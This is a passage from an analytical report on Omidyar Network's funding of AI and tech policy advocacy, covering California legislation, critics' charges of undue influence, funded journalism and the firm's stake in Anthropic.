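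Both sides have also put money into Anthropic. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in 2021 and promised to give any returns to philanthropy. Omidyar Network bought shares with other foundations in 2024. Critics of Open Philanthropy call its ties to Anthropic a conflict of interest, but that criticism is hard to use in Omidyar Network's favor because Omidyar Network invested in the company too.

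Omidyar Network's money therefore funds work that EA donors mostly do not, especially on labor and market power. The evidence that the two have opposed each other over legislation is much weaker, and they were allies on the most prominent California bills.

### The California record

California offers the best test of whether the grants change anything. Omidyar Network put more than $10 million into the state over about 18 months to October 2025, Pluribus News reported. The recipients included research organizations and private companies as well as advocacy groups, so this was not a lobbying budget. The firm also endorsed 17 AI-related bills in the 2025 session and later withdrew one endorsement. Newsom signed nine:

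| Bill | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| SB 53 | Sets safety and transparency rules for developers of the largest AI models, protects whistleblowers and establishes CalCompute |
| SB 361 | Makes data brokers disclose more about the information they hold |
| SB 763 | Raises penalties for breaking the state's antitrust law |
| AB 56 | Requires warning labels on social media for users under 18 |
| AB 316 | Stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously |
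| AB 325 | Applies antitrust law to price-fixing by algorithm |
| AB 566 | Requires browsers to offer a single opt-out from the sale and sharing of data |
| AB 853 | Requires large platforms to label AI-generated content |
| AB 940 | Promotes the state's quantum technology industry |

The list uses the term "AI-related" loosely, since AB 940 is an economic development bill for a different technology. It also leaves out the firm's defeats. CalMatters' *Omidyar Network* records the firm's support for SB 7, on automated decisions about workers, and AB 1331, on workplace surveillance. Both were among the main worker protections the firm supported, and neither became law that year.

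Grantees kept their own tallies of the bills they supported. The Tech Oversight Project's California branch backed seven bills, and Newsom signed six. A technology initiative of California Common Cause, a good-government group, supported twelve, four of which became law. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, sponsored two. Newsom signed the one on warning labels and vetoed the one on companion chatbots. Adding these tallies together would be misleading, because several groups can count the same bill.

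Deb called the number of signed bills "a very immediate metric of success". That number is easy to count but shows little about what caused the bills to pass. A funder that endorses popular bills will have a high success rate even if it has no influence, and one that takes on harder fights may do more good but win less often. The share of bills signed ranged from a third to six-sevenths among the grantees, and this difference could be due entirely to which bills they chose.

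Omidyar Network's endorsements also came too late to have mattered much to the drafting. It announced them in August 2025, with only weeks left in the session. CalMatters lists one appearance by its lobbyist at a hearing, for SB 53 on September 11, and by then other people had done most of the work on the bill. Any effect the firm had more likely came through its earlier grants.

It is at least plausible that an Omidyar Network grant helped SB 53 become law. Economic Security Project Action, the firm's partner for work on public alternatives to commercial AI, received its $400,000 grant in late 2023. The group's California arm then co-sponsored SB 53, which in California means helping to shape and promote a bill, and the law provides for public computing. The grant probably helped the group sustain a campaign of several years. But Wiener and the other sponsors also wanted a law, and Omidyar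 Network itself thanked "responsible industry leaders" for their part in the session. Interviews with legislators, or a comparison with similar bills that had no funded sponsor, would be better evidence of the grant's effect than the fact that the bill was signed.

Newsom's vetoes are consistent with heavy industry influence, though again they don't prove it. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2025), in *California Tech Legislation Roundup*, counted six major technology bills he vetoed in 2025. Some of the same subjects fared better in 2026. By mid-September, he had signed several bills on chatbots and independent audits, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*.

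One of the audit bills, SB 813, was an Omidyar Network priority. It creates a voluntary system in which the state sets goals for safety, privacy and accuracy, and accredited experts check whether AI systems meet them. Deb (2026) recommended it to its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, as "flexible, market-based", a description that does not suggest a campaign against the industry. Newsom signed the bill on September 9, according to the California State Senate's *2026 Legislative and Budget Packages* (2026). The firm also supported AB 1405, the companion bill on auditors, which the legislature passed and Newsom had probably signed by then.

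The firm's other endorsements that summer covered much of its policy program. Omidyar Network (2026) backed AB 1776, which would extend California's antitrust law to anticompetitive conduct by a single company. In another letter, it supported AB 2246, a revision of the state's design code for children's online services that followed a federal appeals court ruling on the original. It also endorsed stronger rights to have personal data deleted and a bill on public participation in government as AI spreads. These endorsements should count as successes only if the bills became law.

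A single year's legislative results can be misleading, as the workplace rules show. McNerney returned in 2026 with SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which bars employers from firing or disciplining anyone solely on the output of an automated system. Newsom signed it on September 30, a year after vetoing SB 7, the earlier bill that Omidyar Network supported. Grants that looked wasted in October 2025 may have helped sustain support for the idea. But unions had their own reasons to keep pressing for it and might have succeeded without the grants.

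## The case that the money is itself undue influence

Critics of Omidyar Network accuse it of making one donor's views look like a broad movement, hiding its part in campaigns, paying for news coverage, and owning shares in a company that its policy work affects. Most of these critics work in the technology industry or for conservative groups and media. An exception is Glenn Greenwald, a journalist who co-founded a news site with Pierre Omidyar's money.

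### The echo chamber

Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress, a coalition funded by technology companies, told Pluribus News that Omidyar Network's strategy was to create and fund many nonprofits that together form "kind of an echo chamber". A legislator who hears the same argument from five groups may take it for the view of five constituencies, even if one funder supports them all. Pluribus News named five grantees involved in policymaking in Sacramento: California Common Cause, Common Sense Media, Economic Security Project Action, TechEquity and the Tech Oversight Project's California branch. Technology companies also approach legislators through several trade groups at once, so the charge applies to them too, though that doesn't make it wrong.

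The word "create" is too strong for most of these groups. Two grantees, Common Cause and Public Citizen, were founded in 1970 and 1971, decades before Omidyar Network existed. James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, said the firm's money had allowed the organization to "deepen and expand" its reach. The charge fits the Tech Oversight Project's California branch better, because that branch opened in 2025, while the firm was putting millions of dollars into the state.

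The best example of grantees taking the same position concerns Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. The Washington Free Beacon's *Mystery Solved* (2023) counted about $2 million in Omidyar grants to six groups that had criticized Musk, in addition to money for the campaign group Accountable Tech. The Open Markets Institute, which had received $900,000, asked federal agencies to investigate the purchase. The Tech Oversight Project ($400,000) and the Center for American Progress ($200,000) signed a letter to Twitter's advertisers. The director of Fight for the Future ($95,000) urged activists to leave the platform. Few people who read these statements would have known that the groups shared a funder. But most of the groups were progressive organizations with other reasons to oppose Musk, and they might have said the same things without the grants. The Free Beacon is a conservative site,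 and the Republican donor Paul Singer has been a major backer.

A funder's influence over a group depends largely on how much of the group's budget it supplies. Omidyar Network supplied about an eighth of American Compass's budget in 2024. Losing that money would hurt the organization but probably would not close it.

Accountable Tech is harder to assess because it is a trade name of the North Fund, a nonprofit that runs many campaigns under different names. The Free Beacon put the North Fund's size at $66 million. Omidyar Network's October 2022 grant of $209,500 for Accountable Tech was about 0.3 percent of that, but it may have been a large share of Accountable Tech's own budget.

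AI Now gets money from both Humanity AI's pooled fund and Omidyar Network's foundation. Having more funders makes a group less dependent on Omidyar Network, but if those funders coordinate their grants, the group may face much the same preferences from all of them. Kovacevich's charge is therefore stronger against like-minded foundations acting together than against Omidyar Network alone. But the firm has also funded American Compass, and its California grantees backed different sets of bills, which suggests that it doesn't require all its grantees to take the same position.

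### Hidden backing

In October 2021, Politico reported that Omidyar was helping to pay for the campaign around Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who had leaked internal documents to The Wall Street Journal. The Hill's *Ebay founder funding Facebook whistleblower* summarizes the report. Omidyar had given $150,000 in 2020 to Whistleblower Aid, the nonprofit that provided Haugen's lawyers, and Luminate was managing her press and government relations in Europe. Haugen's spokesperson, former Obama aide Bill Burton, also led public affairs for the Center for Humane Technology, which received Omidyar money.

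Haugen testified before a Senate panel on October 5, about two weeks before Politico's story. The story's opening, reprinted in RealClearPolicy's *The Tech Billionaire Aiding the Facebook Whistleblower*, described Omidyar's support as "previously unreported", so the public had watched the hearing without knowing about the support.

Reports differ on which Omidyar organization paid the $150,000. Fast Company's *Meet the tech billionaire behind the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen* (2021) and The Week's *The founder of eBay is reportedly helping Frances Haugen take on Facebook* attribute it to Omidyar's "foundation", while Newser's *Frances Haugen's Fight Has a Billionaire Backer* (2021) names Luminate. "Foundation" is ambiguous because the Omidyars have set up more than one. Luminate, not Omidyar Network, handled the European press work. Omidyar Network's clearest involvement was a blog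 post praising technology whistleblowers, published the same day as Politico's story. The episode is therefore better evidence about the Omidyars' giving as a whole than about Omidyar Network.

Whistleblower Aid received the $150,000 the year before the leak, so it was probably not meant for Haugen in particular. Still, it was more than twice the $67,114 that 1,071 donors gave to a public GoFundMe appeal, *Support Frances Haugen, Facebook's Whistleblower*. Omidyar's money may have brought Haugen's documents more attention, but it does not affect whether they were genuine. The fair complaint is about the delay in disclosure.

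Accountable Tech is a clearer case, because Omidyar Network itself made the grants. In 2022 Accountable Tech and UltraViolet, a progressive group that had received $50,000 from Omidyar, organized a letter urging Twitter's advertisers to withdraw if Musk restored banned politicians' accounts. In February 2023, after Accountable Tech had avoided questions about its donors for months, the Washington Free Beacon found $509,500 in grants to the group listed on Omidyar Network's website. After the outlet asked for comment, the site showed only one of them, for $209,500. Grants to the Tech Oversight Project and Data for Progress had also disappeared.

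Beth Kanter, a spokeswoman for the firm, said it had removed expired grants the Friday before the outlet contacted the firm. The reporters still saw the old entries that weekend. A delay in updating the site could explain this, and the removals may have been routine. But a list that drops expired grants makes past support hard to trace. The foundation's grants stay on its tax returns, but a grant from the LLC could disappear from the public record.

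Kanter denied that the firm had ordered the Twitter campaign and said it does "not direct their day-to-day activities". No evidence contradicts this. But Omidyar Network approved two more awards to Accountable Tech, totaling $350,000, in September and October 2023, well after the Free Beacon had asked about the campaign. A funder that renews its support in those circumstances at least tolerates the work.

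### Free speech and dependence on one donor

In *Pierre Omidyar's Financing of the Facebook "Whistleblower" Campaign Reveals a Great Deal*, Greenwald objects that a few billionaires are paying to narrow what people may say online. He argues that campaigns against "disinformation" and "extremism" are in practice campaigns to police political speech, and that Omidyar funds many of them. When he wrote the piece, Haugen, the whistleblower, was testifying to British lawmakers about a bill to punish companies for harmful content.

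Some of the Omidyars' grants concerned removing posts. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, a news service that grew out of a conservative website, Democracy Fund gave $130,000 to the Center for Internet Security for a portal where people could report election misinformation in 2020. The platforms still decided what to take down. Much of what Omidyar Network supports, such as antitrust enforcement and data privacy, would not restrict speech at all. Greenwald's objection applies best to the work on disinformation, including Luminate's project Reset, and to rules about harmful content.

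Greenwald also explained how a donor might influence people without giving them orders. Omidyar was almost the only funder of The Intercept, the news site Greenwald helped found in 2013. Greenwald says Omidyar promised never to interfere with its journalism and kept that promise for eight years, even when Greenwald attacked causes and groups Omidyar supported. But the editors had high salaries, few comparable jobs to go to and no need for paying readers. Greenwald thinks they came to avoid anything that might displease Omidyar, often unconsciously.

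Greenwald had quit The Intercept after a dispute with these editors over an article about Joe Biden, so his account is not neutral. His claim is also hard to test, because an editor who shares a donor's opinions will behave much like one who fears the donor. Greenwald's years of open dissent show that Omidyar's money did not rule out disagreement. The argument is most convincing where one donor pays for nearly everything, as at The Intercept, and less so for a grantee with several large funders.

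### Paid-for journalism

Omidyar Network also funds reporting on the subjects it wants governments to act on. For example, it gave the Associated Press (AP) a $250,000 grant. The AP discloses the funding and states that it alone is responsible for the content.

The Guardian was slower to tell readers about a possible conflict of interest. In February 2026 it launched "Reworked", a series on how AI is changing work, in partnership with Omidyar Network. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *The Guardian’s funding relationship with liberal group Omidyar raises conflict of interest* reported that the series did not at first mention Omidyar Network's investment in Anthropic. The newspaper later added a notice disclosing the shares, but not their number or value. Michael Morris of the Media Research Center, a conservative group that monitors the press, said that failing to disclose such a conflict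 is "a clear violation of journalistic ethics". The Guardian replied that a "strict firewall" separates its funding from its editorial decisions, and Omidyar Network pointed to the Guardian's statement that its own journalists commission and produce the work.

A similar complaint followed in November 2026, this time about an article on Anthropic itself. The American site ZeroHedge reported that Jasmine Sun, a new AI writer for the opinion section of The New York Times, had received $50,000 from Omidyar Network's reporter-in-residence program earlier that year. 凤凰网's *纽约时报AI专栏作者被曝接受Anthropic投资方资助，刊文未披露资金关系引独立性争议* (2026), a Chinese account of that report, notes that the Times published Sun's essay on what Anthropic's employees believe on November 18, the day the company priced its IPO. The essay did not mention the $50,000. Omidyar Network said its resident reporters have complete editorial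 freedom, and 凤凰网 noted that there was no direct evidence of interference. Of the three cases, this is the most serious lapse in disclosure, because the writer had recently taken money from an Anthropic shareholder.

None of these reports identifies a sentence that changed because of the money. Influence over the choice of subjects is more likely. A grant for reporting on generative AI will produce more stories about generative AI, and the Guardian series covered AI's effect on workers, which is also part of Omidyar Network's policy program. A firewall can protect reporters' conclusions without affecting which topics attract funding.

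Other funders are now spending much more on AI journalism. In October 2026 the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pledged to spend $10 million on journalism by the end of 2027, 40 times the AP grant. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) described the center as close to the AI safety movement. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*, reported that the first grant was $480,000 for an NPR video podcast, *Machine Gods*, with another $250,000 going to NPR separately. According to Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in a database of AI safety grants, Coefficient Giving has supplied 89 percent of the roughly $26 million the center has received. Tarbell had also funded Sun's August 2026 article about data centers, which disclosed the support.

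AI companies pay for journalism too. Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* that OpenAI added $10 million to a newsroom fellowship program at the Lenfest Institute, which supports local news, with half of it given as credit for OpenAI's own products. Crozier's (2026) Washington Examiner article, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, made a related complaint about organizations that warn of AI's harms. Readers have good reason to worry about how much AI coverage depends on interested funders, but Omidyar Network is a fairly small one.

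### The Anthropic shares

Omidyar Network acquired its stake in Anthropic through the bankruptcy of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, whose estate sold nearly 30 million Anthropic shares for $884 million in 2024. ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat* reported that the Ford Foundation invested $5 million, Omidyar Network $1.5 million and the Nathan Cummings Foundation $1 million for a combined total of just under 250,000 shares. At about $30 a share, Omidyar Network's portion would be just under 50,000 shares, though Omidyar Network's own announcement could be read as giving 50,000 as the total for all three. Ford is an investor in ImpactAlpha, and both Ford and Omidyar Network have sponsored its projects.

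Omidyar Network (2024) said it bought shares in Anthropic because of the company's reputation for transparency, accountability and safety. It praised the principles that govern Anthropic's model, Claude, and the use of 1,000 Americans' views in shaping them. It also liked the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake that chooses some of the directors. After the turmoil at OpenAI in 2023, Omidyar Network hoped that investors who shared Anthropic's mission would help protect it.

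Kubzansky told ImpactAlpha that the investors' main request was for workers to have a say when companies adopt AI. They had no special agreement to enforce this, and Kubzansky said they were "under no illusions" about their influence. Some other foundations declined to join because they doubted that Anthropic needed their money when it already had so much. The three investors acknowledged that their names might make Anthropic look more responsible than it was, and said they would sell if the company failed to live up to its values.

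The shares have since become far more valuable. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, valuing it at $1.5 trillion. ZeroHedge's report, as relayed by 凤凰网, put Omidyar Network's stake at more than $55 million when trading opened, about 37 times what the firm paid, which implies that it had not sold its shares. Multiplying the 2024 share count by the new price gives a much lower figure, probably because Anthropic has split its shares since then. The $55 million figure is therefore plausible but not certain.

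Even at that value, the stake is only about 0.004 percent of Anthropic and gives the firm almost no power over the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the founders a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board. The firm hopes to protect Anthropic's mission as a shareholder, but it can do little unless the company's leaders choose to listen.

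Anthropic's success matters more to the firm than the firm's votes do to Anthropic. The $55 million is more than twice what Omidyar Network's foundation awarded in 2025, but only about 0.25% of Omidyar's personal net worth, which Greenwald put at $22 billion in 2021.

Omidyar Network's policy positions do not consistently favor Anthropic, though both organizations supported SB 53 and opposed the 2025 proposal in Congress for a moratorium on state AI laws. Safety rules may suit a company that already presents itself as careful, especially if they cost its rivals more. But Omidyar Network also backed AB 316, the bill on liability for harm caused by AI, and workplace rules that would constrain employers who buy AI products. Its antitrust work is aimed partly at Google, a competitor of Anthropic and a major investor in it. It also funds AI Now, a persistent critic of the large AI companies. A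 firm that mainly wanted to raise the value of its Anthropic shares would have little reason to pay for much of this. The conflict of interest remains and is sharpest when Omidyar Network pays for journalism about Anthropic or supports a bill that the company also wants.
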